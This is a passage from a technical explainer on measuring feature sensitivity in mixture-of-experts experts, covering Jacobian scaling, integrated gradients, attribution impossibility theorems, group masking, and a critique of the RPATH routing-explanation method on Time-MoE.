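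Suppose a lender's model has two experts, each of which computes a single risk score from an applicant's income, age and debt ratio (debt divided by income). These are their derivatives for two applicants:

| Expert | Applicant | Routing weight | Income, per dollar | Age, per year | Debt ratio, per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −0.00025 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 0.1 | −0.00025 | −0.2 | 11 |
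| B | 1 | 0.1 | −0.0005 | 0.5 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | −0.0005 | 0.5 | 54 |

**Units.** For expert A, income's derivative is by far the smallest in magnitude. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its derivative −0.25, a thousand times larger, and income overtakes age even though the expert hasn't changed. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) notes that the columns of a table differ in meaning, scale and distribution, which makes it hard to define a natural distance between two rows. For the same reason, a one-unit step means something different in each column.

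Multiplying each sensitivity by its input's standard deviation removes the input's units. If income has a standard deviation of $20,000, age 10 years and the debt ratio 0.5, expert A's sensitivities for applicant 1 become −5, 2 and 0.5 points of risk per standard deviation, so income now ranks first. These numbers extend the local slope over a whole standard deviation, so they do not predict the effect of a change that large if the expert saturates.

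The standard deviations should come from the same dataset for all experts. If each expert had its own, an expert that received only high earners would get a lower income score just because its applicants had similar incomes. Using standard deviations also lowers the scores of rare yes-or-no features. A flag that is true for half the applicants has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that is true for 1% has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the rare flag gets a fifth of the score for the same effect. That is reasonable when summarizing the whole population, but not when explaining the result for an applicant who has the flag. The plain difference is more informative there.

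**Outputs.** The lender's experts have one output each, so the square root in the formula just removes the sign. With several outputs, it matters whether one adds up the absolute values or takes the square root of the summed squares, as it did for the toy expert. The square root has two advantages for hidden states. Rotating the output space doesn't change it, which matters when the individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Random projections can also estimate it, which is why Hoffman and colleagues preferred it to the sum of absolute values.

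Dividing by m before taking the root makes scores comparable between experts with different numbers of outputs. If the outputs have different units, such as a price and a temperature, each needs dividing by its own standard deviation first, or the one with the larger numbers will dominate the score. If only one output matters to the user, it's better to score that output alone than to use any norm.

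**Signs.** After scaling, expert A's sensitivity to age is +2 for applicant 1 and −2 for applicant 2. The plain average is 0, which suggests that age has no effect on the expert, while the average of the absolute values is 2. The absolute average is the safer default for measuring reliance, but it hides the direction of the effect, so it's useful to print the signed average next to it. For income, the signed and absolute averages are −5 and 5. They have the same size, so the effect has the same direction for both applicants. For age, the averages differ in size because the direction of the effect depends on the applicant.

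*Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* averages each expert's signed Jacobians, weighted by g_e, and computes the singular values of the result. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Entries with opposite signs cancel in the average, so its largest singular value may be much smaller than the weighted average of the individual largest values, and it cannot exceed that average. A low value can mean that the expert is insensitive, or that it responds strongly but in different ways to different inputs.

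**Routing weights.** If both applicants count equally, expert A's score for the debt ratio is (0.5 + 5.5)/2 = 3, which is higher than its score of 2 for age. With routing weights, the debt ratio's score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, which is lower than the score for age. The sensitivity of 5.5 comes from applicant 2, for whom the model barely uses expert A. Weighting by g_e therefore makes the score reflect mainly the inputs for which the model uses the expert. Equal weights are still appropriate for comparing experts on identical inputs.

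The meaning of the score also depends on the denominator. Dividing by the sum of the routing weights gives the expert's typical sensitivity when the model uses it. Dividing by the number of inputs gives its average share of the layer's sensitivity under fixed routing, which tends to be low for a rarely used expert. An expert with a small sum of weights also has a less reliable score, because only a few inputs determine it, so that sum should be reported with the scores.

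**Normalization.** The default scores, with income first, are 5, 2 and 1 for expert A and 10, 5 and 25 for expert B. If each score is divided by its expert's total, income accounts for 62.5% of A's sensitivity but only 25% of B's. If each score is instead divided by its feature's total over both experts, B accounts for 67% of the sensitivity to income. So A is more sensitive to income relative to its other features, but B is more sensitive to income in absolute terms.

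| Reduction | A: income | A: age | A: debt ratio | B: income | B: age | B: debt ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unscaled, absolute, weighted by g_e | 0.00025 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Scaled, signed, equal weights | −5 | 0 | 3 | −10 | 5 | 17 |
| Scaled, absolute, equal weights | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Default | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Default, share within expert | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
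| Default, share across experts | 33% | 29% | 4% | 67% | 71% | 96% |

The scores are unnormalized by default because one can compute either kind of share from them, but can't recover them from the shares. Shares within an expert are good for describing what it specializes in. Shares across experts can mislead here, since B has the largest share for every feature just because it is more sensitive overall.

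### Reducing an expert to a single number

Some applications also combine all of an expert's feature scores into one number. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) tested three ways of doing this and found that the choice largely determined the result.

The study trained seven experts to recognize emotions in conversations from MELD, a dataset with seven emotion labels. Three experts each used one input type (text, voice or face), three used a pair of these, and the trimodal expert used all three. Each was an XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, so derivatives would have been useless. The study instead used SHAP values, which give each feature a share of the difference between a model's prediction for one input and its average prediction.

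For each utterance, the researchers reduced each expert's absolute SHAP values to their mean, median or sum. A softmax turned the seven resulting numbers into weights, which the system used to average the experts' predictions. The softmax temperature controls how much of the weight goes to the expert with the highest number, and the researchers tuned it on validation data separately for the mean, median and sum.

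| Reduction | Weighted F1 | Average entropy of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.5669 | 1.9454 |
| Median | 0.5682 | 1.9459 |
| Sum | 0.5957 | 0.3912 |

Weighted F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for how common each emotion is. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread, and its maximum for seven experts is 1.9459. With the mean or the median, the weights were therefore almost equal, so the system did little more than average its experts. With the sum, the trimodal expert received the largest weight for every test utterance.

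The reason is that the experts had different numbers of features. The text and voice experts had 768 each, the face expert had 512 and the trimodal expert had 2,048. The trimodal expert's average attribution per feature was relatively low, but its total was high. On a second dataset, CMU-MOSEI, which has three sentiment labels, the sum again did better than the mean, by 0.6519 to 0.6203.

The sum may not identify the right expert for each input. In the MELD comparison, a single classifier with the trimodal expert's design, trained on all the features, scored 0.5955, practically the same as the weighted mixture. In a separate comparison of expert pools, adding just the trimodal expert to the three single-source experts raised the score from 0.5736 to 0.6013, and the full set of seven scored 0.5983. Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar attribute most of the gain to including experts that combine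 sources, rather than to choosing weights for individual utterances. A large attribution means only that the features moved the prediction far from its average, and such a prediction can still be wrong.

This particular problem doesn't arise in a standard mixture-of-experts layer, because all the experts receive the same vector. The mean and the sum over features therefore differ by the same factor for every expert and rank the experts identically. A softmax would still produce different weights from the means than from the sums, unless its temperature changed by that factor.

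The same problem arises when comparing groups of features. The CMU-MOSEI data have 768 text features, 74 sound features and 35 image features. If every feature had the same score, adding the scores would make text look about ten times as important as sound and 22 times as important as images, while averaging them would make all three look equal. The sum better measures how much an expert could respond to text as a whole, while the mean better measures how much it responds to a typical text feature. Group scores should therefore be reported with the number of features in each group.

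## Where small-step sensitivity misleads

A derivative predicts the effect of a small enough step. Most questions about an expert concern larger changes, such as whether its output would stay much the same if a feature were removed. The derivative can give a misleading explanation of these changes even when it is computed correctly.

### Saturation and redundancy

Take an expert that adds two features but never outputs more than 1:

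f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1)

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so small changes to either feature have no effect and both derivatives are zero. Masking either feature alone, by setting it to zero, leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Masking both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Scoring the features one at a time, by derivatives or by masking, would therefore wrongly suggest that the expert's output doesn't depend on either of them.

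This example combines two problems. The output is saturated, meaning it is flat around this input, so derivatives miss the effect of its features. The features are also redundant, since either one is enough to reach the cap, so masking them one at a time misses their effect too. Saturation can occur without redundancy, as in the one-feature network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, but masking x lowers the output from 1 to 0.

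A sigmoid saturates gradually. Its slope falls from 0.25 at a score of 0 to about 0.0025 at a score of 6, so the derivatives of an expert that ends in a sigmoid can shrink a hundredfold when its output is close to 1. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a mixture-of-experts study in pathology, differentiates a concept's score before the sigmoid for this reason. This avoids saturation in the final sigmoid, but not in units further inside the network.

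### Interactions

For the expert f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other. At (3, 0.1) the derivatives are 0.1 and 3, so x2 ranks first, and at (0.1, 3) the ranking is reversed. At (0, 0) both derivatives are zero, although raising both features to 1 raises the output to 1. Many language-model experts contain similar products because they multiply the outputs of their gate and up projections.

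At (1, 1), masking either feature lowers the product by 1, so the separate drops add up to 2, but masking both lowers it by only 1. For the capped expert, the separate drops add up to 0, which is less than the joint drop. If the sum is smaller than the joint drop, the features are redundant, and if it is larger, they depend on each other. Checking every pair is manageable for an expert with 30 features, which has 435 pairs, but one with 2,048 features has about 2.1 million.

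### Correlated features

Suppose an expert forecasts electricity demand from two thermometers on the same roof, whose readings were identical throughout the training data. For any number c, the function

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + c(x1 − x2)

outputs 2t when both thermometers read t, so the data can't determine c. The derivatives are 1 + c and 1 − c. With c = 0 they are equal. With c = 10 they are 11 and −9, as if demand rose with one thermometer and fell with the other. These derivatives are correct, but they describe a step to an input where the thermometers disagree, which never occurred in training. Raising both readings together changes the output by 2 per degree whatever c is, so it's safer to move strongly correlated features as a group.

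*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) treats a feature as safe to discard if it doesn't affect the output within the range of the data. By that standard, either thermometer can be discarded, because 2·x2 gives the right output on every input that occurs, but they can't both be discarded.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated features with equal effects and symmetric causal roles. For any model that ranks one feature above the other, another equally accurate model has the reverse ranking. In a simulation with two such features, the order of their SHAP scores flipped about half the time at every level of correlation. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the order of two equally important features is random even when they are uncorrelated.

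A router can also create correlations between features. If it sends an expert only inputs where x1 and x2 are nearly equal, the expert's training barely constrains c, even if the two features are unrelated in the full dataset. A check for correlations should therefore use the inputs the expert receives.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, the method that Nguyen ran on OLMoE, to deal with saturation. A feature's score is its average gradient along the path from the baseline x′ (the blank input, often all zeros) to the input x, times the distance the feature has moved:

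IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the capped expert, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). The features sum to 2α, which stays below the cap for the first half of the path. Both derivatives are 1 in that half and 0 in the rest, so each feature scores 0.5. The scores add up to the full change in output, which is 1. This property is called completeness.

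The product x1·x2 gets the same scores, and so does a plain average of the two features. The product's derivatives at (α, α) are both α, which averages 0.5.

| Expert | Derivatives at (1, 1) | Drop if x1 is masked | Drop if both are masked | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(x1 + x2, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x1·x2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

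SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, also gives each feature 0.5 in all three cases. Both methods divide the total change sensibly, but you can't tell from their scores whether the expert needs one feature, both or neither in particular.

Integrated gradients don't fix the thermometer problem either. That expert is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. With c = 10, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) again gives scores of 11 and −9, even though the two readings are equal at every point on the path.

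In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the change in output, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the two and adding steps if they don't match.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline, the input where the path begins. If the capped expert's features average 0.5 and the baseline is the average input, the output is 1 along the whole path, so both scores are zero. This mistake is easy to make with standardized data, where the all-zero vector is the average input. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. For text, they use the all-zero embedding, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input.

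Taking a different path from the same baseline can also change the scores. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path gives x1 the full change of 1, because x1 is the smaller feature throughout. Adding the features one at a time and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also argued that axioms single out the straight path, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and provide four repaired sets of axioms.

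### When the path crosses a routing boundary

When we explain an expert's contribution, the router may switch experts somewhere along the path from the baseline to the input. For example, the earlier expert A outputs 3x1 + x2, and top-1 routing selects it when x3 is positive. A doesn't run at the baseline (0, 0, −1), so its contribution is 0 there, compared with 4 at the input (1, 1, 1).

With fixed routing, A runs along the whole path and the scores are (3, 1, 0), which add up to 4. With free routing, A runs only on the second half, so the scores are (1.5, 0.5, 0). The missing 2 is the jump when A switches on at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Changing the baseline for x3 from −1 to −3 halves the score for x1 to 0.75, because A then runs only on the last quarter of the path.

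*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the method to functions with jumps, if each jump occurs at a threshold in a single feature, as in a decision tree. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that the extended method then attributes the whole jump to that feature. In the example, this would give (1.5, 0.5, 2). Most routers combine many features in each score, so their boundaries aren't single-feature thresholds and the extension doesn't apply.

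Sampling more points along the path doesn't capture the jump in output when the router switches experts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested this in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4 by replacing selected experts in up to three layers. They used first and second derivatives to predict how the replacement would change the model's preference between two answers. Going from 5 to 20 sample points left the average error practically unchanged on Qwen (0.05692 and 0.05691) and reduced it slightly on Gemma (0.11515 to 0.11344). Keeping the later layers' choice of experts fixed cut the error by more than 98% in both models, while the average effect of the replacement stayed above 90% of its normal size. The experiment replaced experts rather than changing input features, but the derivatives fail for the same reason in both cases. The researchers' correction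 reduced the error when later layers could choose their experts freely, though it currently takes more computation than running the altered model.

Fixed routing is better for explaining what an expert computes, and free routing is better for explaining why its contribution differs from the baseline. Choosing a baseline that activates the same set of experts as the input can avoid the jumps. If the router's scores are linear in the layer's input, every point on the straight line between the two activates that set too. One such baseline is the average of all inputs that activate the set, although it may already be saturated, like the average input above. The guarantee doesn't hold for a straight line drawn at the model's input, because earlier layers bend it into a curve before it reaches the router.

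Even where the path is well defined, shares of attribution need to be reported with the baseline and the treatment of routing. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) used integrated gradients to trace the activation of experts in a language model, and linked an average of 28% of the attribution to specific attention heads. A different baseline or treatment of routing could change that percentage even if the model stayed the same.

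### Experts with many outputs

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) extends integrated gradients to vector outputs with the integrated Jacobian. For each feature, this method averages the feature's column of the Jacobian along the path and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved. This gives one vector per feature, and these vectors add up to the change in the output vector.

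The toy expert has outputs x1² + 5·x2 and x1·x2. Along the path from (0, 0) to (3, 2), its integrated Jacobian is (9, 3) for x1 and (10, 3) for x2. These add up to (19, 6), the total change in the expert's output. To get one number per feature, Crabbé and colleagues take the dot product of each vector with the total change and divide by its squared length. This gives 0.48 for x1 and 0.52 for x2. Ranking the features by the column lengths of the ordinary Jacobian at (3, 2) puts x1 first instead.

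These projected scores don't require the full Jacobian. They equal the integrated gradients of a single number, the dot product of the expert's output with the total change, divided by the squared length of that change. With 50 steps and 2,048 outputs, that takes 50 backward passes instead of 102,400. However, a feature gets no credit for moving the output at right angles to the total change. The scores are undefined if the expert's output is the same at the input and the baseline.

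### The impossibility theorem

The three experts in the table have identical attributions but respond differently when x1 changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem can arise with any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients (for sufficiently smooth functions) and the usual version of SHAP. Completeness is defined as above, with an average over baselines if there are several. Linearity means that if a function is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

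The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The class of possible functions must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this last condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

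Two experts with one feature show how the proof works:

f_up(x) = x
f_down(x) = (11/9)·ReLU(x) − (20/9)·ReLU(x − 0.9)

Two functions of one feature can both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Every complete method must then give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. If raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9, the score can't show whether a small increase in x raises or lowers the output. Changing a function only near the baseline can give the feature any score without altering the function's behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features.

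The formal result concerns a user who must distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as a rising and a falling output, from the scores alone. In the worst case over the allowed functions, the user can do no better than guessing, because the rate of correct detections can't exceed the rate of false alarms.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used each method to judge, over small ranges of each feature, whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

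Part of the result for the first question may come from the test itself. The researchers took a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, but integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the feature's value minus its baseline. For f(x) = x at x = −1, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 and the score is −1. The rule can therefore fail even for a linear function when the feature is below its baseline. This may be one reason a baseline of average values generally did worse than one of minimum values. For the second question, the researchers used only the size of the scores, so this objection doesn't apply.

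The theorem does not cover every method or every function. If a function is known to be linear, these methods recover its slopes exactly. The theorem excludes plain gradients because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly detect sensitivity for small enough steps. The proof also leaves out conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, although the researchers expect a similar result there. Running the function many times can also answer the question directly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steep the function can be, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together.

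### Replies to the theorem

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model could be computing to a less complex set. By this standard, even gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. This doesn't contradict the positive result for gradients, because the slope at one point doesn't limit what the function does a fixed distance away.

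Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. A simple case shows why such conditions help. If an expert's slope changes by at most 2 per unit of input, using the derivative to predict the effect of a 0.1 step gives an error of at most 0.01. For x², increasing x from 3 to 3.1 gives a predicted rise of 0.6 and a true rise of 0.61.

Other papers give up the properties that the theorem requires. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows that its own method has neither property, because the method only compares scores with one another, and adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. The proof doesn't apply to such methods, but their scores may still be unreliable.

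For a single expert, the theorem's conditions are easy to meet because the function f_down needs just two ReLU units, far fewer than a typical expert has. Linear experts, such as those in the Reacher controller, are an exception. With free top-k routing, the jumps can make integrated gradients lose completeness. The theorem then no longer applies to them, but their scores leave out part of the change. SHAP compares outputs instead of adding up derivatives, so it stays complete across jumps and the theorem still applies to it.

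Running one expert alone takes much less compute than running the whole model, which makes it practical to test each feature across a realistic range. Testing 20 values for each of 30 features takes 600 runs per input, compared with 60 for central differences. The resulting curves show where the output flattens or changes direction. However, each curve still varies only one feature, so the capped expert's curves at (1, 1) would be flat as either feature is lowered to zero.

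## Masking larger parts of the input

Masking several features together reveals effects that single-feature tests miss when features are redundant. Redundancy is common among neighbouring features, such as consecutive sensor readings or adjoining patches of an image. In a smooth temperature series, deleting one reading removes little information because its value can be estimated from the readings on either side, but that becomes harder when ten in a row are deleted.

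To score a group of features G, one chooses a quantity q to explain and computes

Δ(G) = ‖q(x) − q(x with G replaced)‖

The double bars stand for the absolute value of a number or the length of a vector. Each group takes one extra run, whatever its size. The calculation uses no derivatives, so it works for decision trees and captures the jumps that occur under top-k routing. However, a large effect doesn't show which members of the group caused it.

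### Group size, overlap and sharing out the effect

A version of the earlier capped expert receives six time steps, all equal to 1, and computes min(x3 + x4, 1). We slide a window along the series one step at a time, set the values inside it to zero and record the drop in output. Each step's score is the average drop over the windows that contain it.

| Window width | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
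| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking one step at a time identifies no important steps, while masking windows of two identifies exactly the right ones. Wider windows also raise the scores of neighbouring steps. With windows of four, all six steps get the same score, because every window contains both x3 and x4. The best width depends on how far the redundancy extends, which is rarely known in advance, so it's worth trying several.

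How far the window moves each time also matters. If windows of two move two steps at a time, they cover steps 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and one of them still contains the pair. But an expert that used x2 and x3 instead would get zeros everywhere, because no window contains both. Moving the window by half its width avoids most such misses, because any run of features up to half as long as the window then fits inside at least one window, as long as the windows reach the end of the series.

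Adding up the drops instead of averaging them biases the scores against steps near the ends of the series, because fewer windows cover them. With 96 steps and windows of 40 that move five steps at a time, a step in the middle falls in eight windows and the first step in only one. Groups of different sizes can be compared by dividing each group's effect by its number of members. For example, a drop of 0.8 from masking 40 steps is 0.02 per step, less than the 0.04 per step for a drop of 0.2 from masking five steps.

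Sliding windows can still miss redundancy between distant parts of a series. Electricity demand follows a daily pattern, so masking Tuesday leaves much the same information in Monday and Wednesday. Masking the same hours on every day can help, as can masking several windows at once in different combinations. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) groups several such methods into one family, including RISE, LIME and Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. Shapley values usually need approximation because the number of combinations doubles with each added input, but eight windows of 12 steps have only 256 combinations, few enough to run them all.

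### The replacement value

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts existing methods by the value they put in place of a masked feature. Occlusion and RISE use zeros. KernelSHAP, a practical implementation of SHAP, uses marginal replacement, which draws values from other inputs regardless of the features that remain. SHAP's original definition uses conditional replacement, which draws values that fit the remaining features.

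With the two thermometers on the same roof, marginal replacement may pair a January reading with a July one, a combination the expert never saw in training. Conditional replacement replaces the masked reading with the other thermometer's, so nothing changes and the score is zero, even if the expert uses only the masked thermometer. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which marginal replacement can force a model to extrapolate when features are correlated, while conditional replacement changes the question. Masking the correlated features as a group helps because replacing both readings with the pair from another day keeps them consistent with each other and still removes the original information.

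Deleting a word from a text changes its grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great". Methods therefore often replace the word with a padding token or an all-zero embedding, or average the scores over many replacements.

For a time series, the effect of masking with zeros depends on the preprocessing. The published code for Time-MoE, a forecasting model, includes an example that subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a zero there represents the series' average. In raw air-pressure readings of about 990 millibars, a zero would be far outside the range of the data. Even masking with the average creates a flat stretch with a jump at each end, and the router may respond to the jumps. Interpolating across the gap avoids the jumps but preserves the trend, so it removes less information. Repeating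 the calculation with a second replacement value shows which scores depend on the choice of value.

### How RPATH explains routing

*RPATH* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) applies group masking to a mixture-of-experts model in the most detail. It studies Time-MoE-50M, the smallest model from *Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), trained on about 300 billion time points. Each reading in a series becomes one token and passes through 12 layers. In each layer, a router selects two of eight experts, and a separate shared expert always runs. Attention brings in information from earlier readings before the router chooses, so changing one reading can affect the routing of all later ones.

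RPATH works as follows:

1. Run the model on a series of 96 readings and record the routing weights.
2. At one representative position, choose the three experts with the highest routing weights across all 12 layers.
3. Set a window of readings to zero, run the model again and record the absolute change in each chosen expert's routing weight. Slide the window along the series, using widths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 readings.
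4. For each width, combine the changes from all the windows that contain a reading and normalize the result. Then add up the four maps with weights of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15.
5. Alter the regions with the highest scores in 13 ways, such as smoothing, adding noise or reversing the trend, and check whether the router selects different experts.

An optional step adapts the window width to how quickly the series loses its correlation with its own past. Computing the saliency maps takes about 80 model runs per series, or two to five seconds per expert.

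The score is a change in routing weight, so RPATH explains why the router selects an expert, not what the expert computes. The router can select two experts because of the same readings even when their Jacobians are very different. Abraha and Lucet nevertheless describe the maps as showing where experts "attend".

The same masks could explain an expert's output. One would store that output at the chosen position, mask a window of the input, and run the earlier layers again. The new hidden state would then go to the expert, even if the router no longer selects it. The window's score would be the norm of the change in the expert's output. Routing in the earlier layers could be held fixed or allowed to change.

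Abraha and Lucet also infer experts' contributions from routing weights. They conclude that a few experts drive the numerical output because, for one series, the top five had about 45% of the total weight. The weights alone don't show this, because an expert with a high weight may return a very short vector and so contribute little.

RPATH also computes the weights differently from the model as Shi and colleagues define it. Their router applies the softmax before the cutoff, whereas RPATH applies it afterwards. If the model's weights are 0.3 and 0.2, RPATH records 0.6 and 0.4. If a mask then raises the scores of the other six experts until the two weights fall to 0.24 and 0.16, the selected experts' contributions shrink by a fifth, even if their outputs stay the same. RPATH still records 0.6 and 0.4, so it measures no effect.

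### The main results

The main experiment used 20 series from each of five datasets. With three experts per series, this makes 300 expert-series pairs. Four of the datasets contain oil temperatures from electricity transformers, and the fifth contains weather measurements. Some later tests add electricity consumption and road traffic, for a total of 420 pairs.

To compare two experts' maps, Abraha and Lucet use intersection over union (IoU), the number of readings that both maps mark as salient divided by the number that at least one map marks. If one map marks readings 10 to 29 and the other marks 15 to 34, they share 15 of 25 readings and the IoU is 0.6. The mean IoU in the main experiment was 0.677. They call this overlap "ensemble consensus" and interpret it as several experts verifying the same features, rather than specializing in different parts of a series.

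As a control, they altered either the most salient or the least salient region and counted how often the router then selected a different set of experts. The table shows these rates for 60 pairs per dataset, along with the mean overlap of the maps.

| Dataset | Set changed, most salient region | Set changed, least salient region | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 (transformers, hourly) | 41.7% | 13.3% | 0.543 |
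| ETTh2 (transformers, hourly) | 71.7% | 30.0% | 0.733 |
| ETTm1 (transformers, 15 minutes) | 41.7% | 16.7% | 0.533 |
| ETTm2 (transformers, 15 minutes) | 76.7% | 25.0% | 0.690 |
| Weather | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.885 |
| Electricity | 18.3% | 6.7% | 0.469 |
| Traffic | 33.3% | 10.0% | 0.472 |

Over all 420 pairs, the rates were 50.0% for the most salient region and 24.0% for the least salient. Without Weather, they were 47% and 17%. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about routing, and Abraha and Lucet consider it their strongest evidence. The maps made no difference on Weather, where the experts' maps overlap most. Experts' maps can evidently agree closely without identifying the readings that matter most for routing.

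Abraha and Lucet suggest that Weather series are so smooth that all readings matter about equally. Another possible cause is the scale of the data. The Weather series they plot lies between 988 and 992, and the model's mean squared error on Weather is about 974,000, a typical error of 987. A constant forecast of zero would do about as badly. Shi and colleagues report a mean squared error of only 0.160 for the same model on normalized Weather data. Either Abraha and Lucet gave the model raw readings, or they compared normalized forecasts with raw values. If the readings were raw, a zero mask changed each masked reading by nearly a thousand units, which could well change the routing wherever the mask fell.

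### Comparison with simpler maps

Abraha and Lucet also repeated the search for routing changes using three simpler kinds of map.

| Map | Set changed (420 pairs) | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPATH | 50.5% | 0.566 |
| Random scores | 38.3% | 0.339 |
| Uniform scores | 48.1% | 0.000 |
| Masking one reading at a time | 47.4% | 0.994 |

A uniform map, which gives every reading the same score and so contains no information, did almost as well as RPATH, with a difference of about ten cases out of 420. On RPATH's graded scale, which measures how much the expert's routing weight changes, the uniform map scored slightly higher (0.389 compared with 0.377). Abraha and Lucet reply that a uniform map spreads the alteration over the whole series, so a destructive change will affect the routing anyway. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means this test can't show that RPATH's maps are better.

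They therefore rely on the IoU, which is zero for the uniform map even though uniform maps are identical for all experts and so agree perfectly. The score is presumably zero because no value in a uniform map exceeds the salience threshold, which leaves nothing to compare.

Masking one reading at a time gave all the experts for a series the same map, with only about one of the 96 readings above the threshold. These maps had almost no correlation with RPATH's (0.059). Abraha and Lucet dismiss the IoU of 0.994 as trivial because identical maps don't show how the experts differ. But they treat the high overlap at 0.677 as a discovery, which makes the measure hard to interpret. They also don't say which reading was salient. It may be the one at the position where they measured the routing, because its value reaches the router most directly.

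RPATH's more elaborate parts added little in these experiments. Using only windows of ten readings gave a slightly higher average confidence score (0.879) than the full method (0.856). However, that score measures properties such as how concentrated the map is, not whether it is correct.

The method also combines this confidence with the graded routing change into a "focus score". Abraha and Lucet interpret its average of 0.563 as a sign that attention is spread over several windows, but a concentrated map gets the same score if altering its regions changes routing only moderately. The score also depends on the graded scale's thresholds. Changing them produced rankings of the explanations that correlated at −0.12 with the original ranking.

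### Gentle and aggressive changes

Abraha and Lucet classify smoothing, interpolation and replacement by the mean as gentle changes, and zeros, noise and trend reversal as aggressive ones. In the main experiment, gentle changes altered the set of selected experts in 1 of 300 cases and aggressive changes in 299 of 300. Abraha and Lucet call this difference the "stability gap" and conclude that the router selects different experts only when a change destroys the structure of the series.

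The rate for gentle changes varies greatly between the paper's experiments, even though all of these cover the same five datasets:

| Experiment | Set changed by gentle perturbations |
| --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |
| Comparison with simpler maps, gentle changes only | 4.3% of 300 |
| Control, most salient region | 9 of 27 (33.3%) |
| Control, least salient region | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

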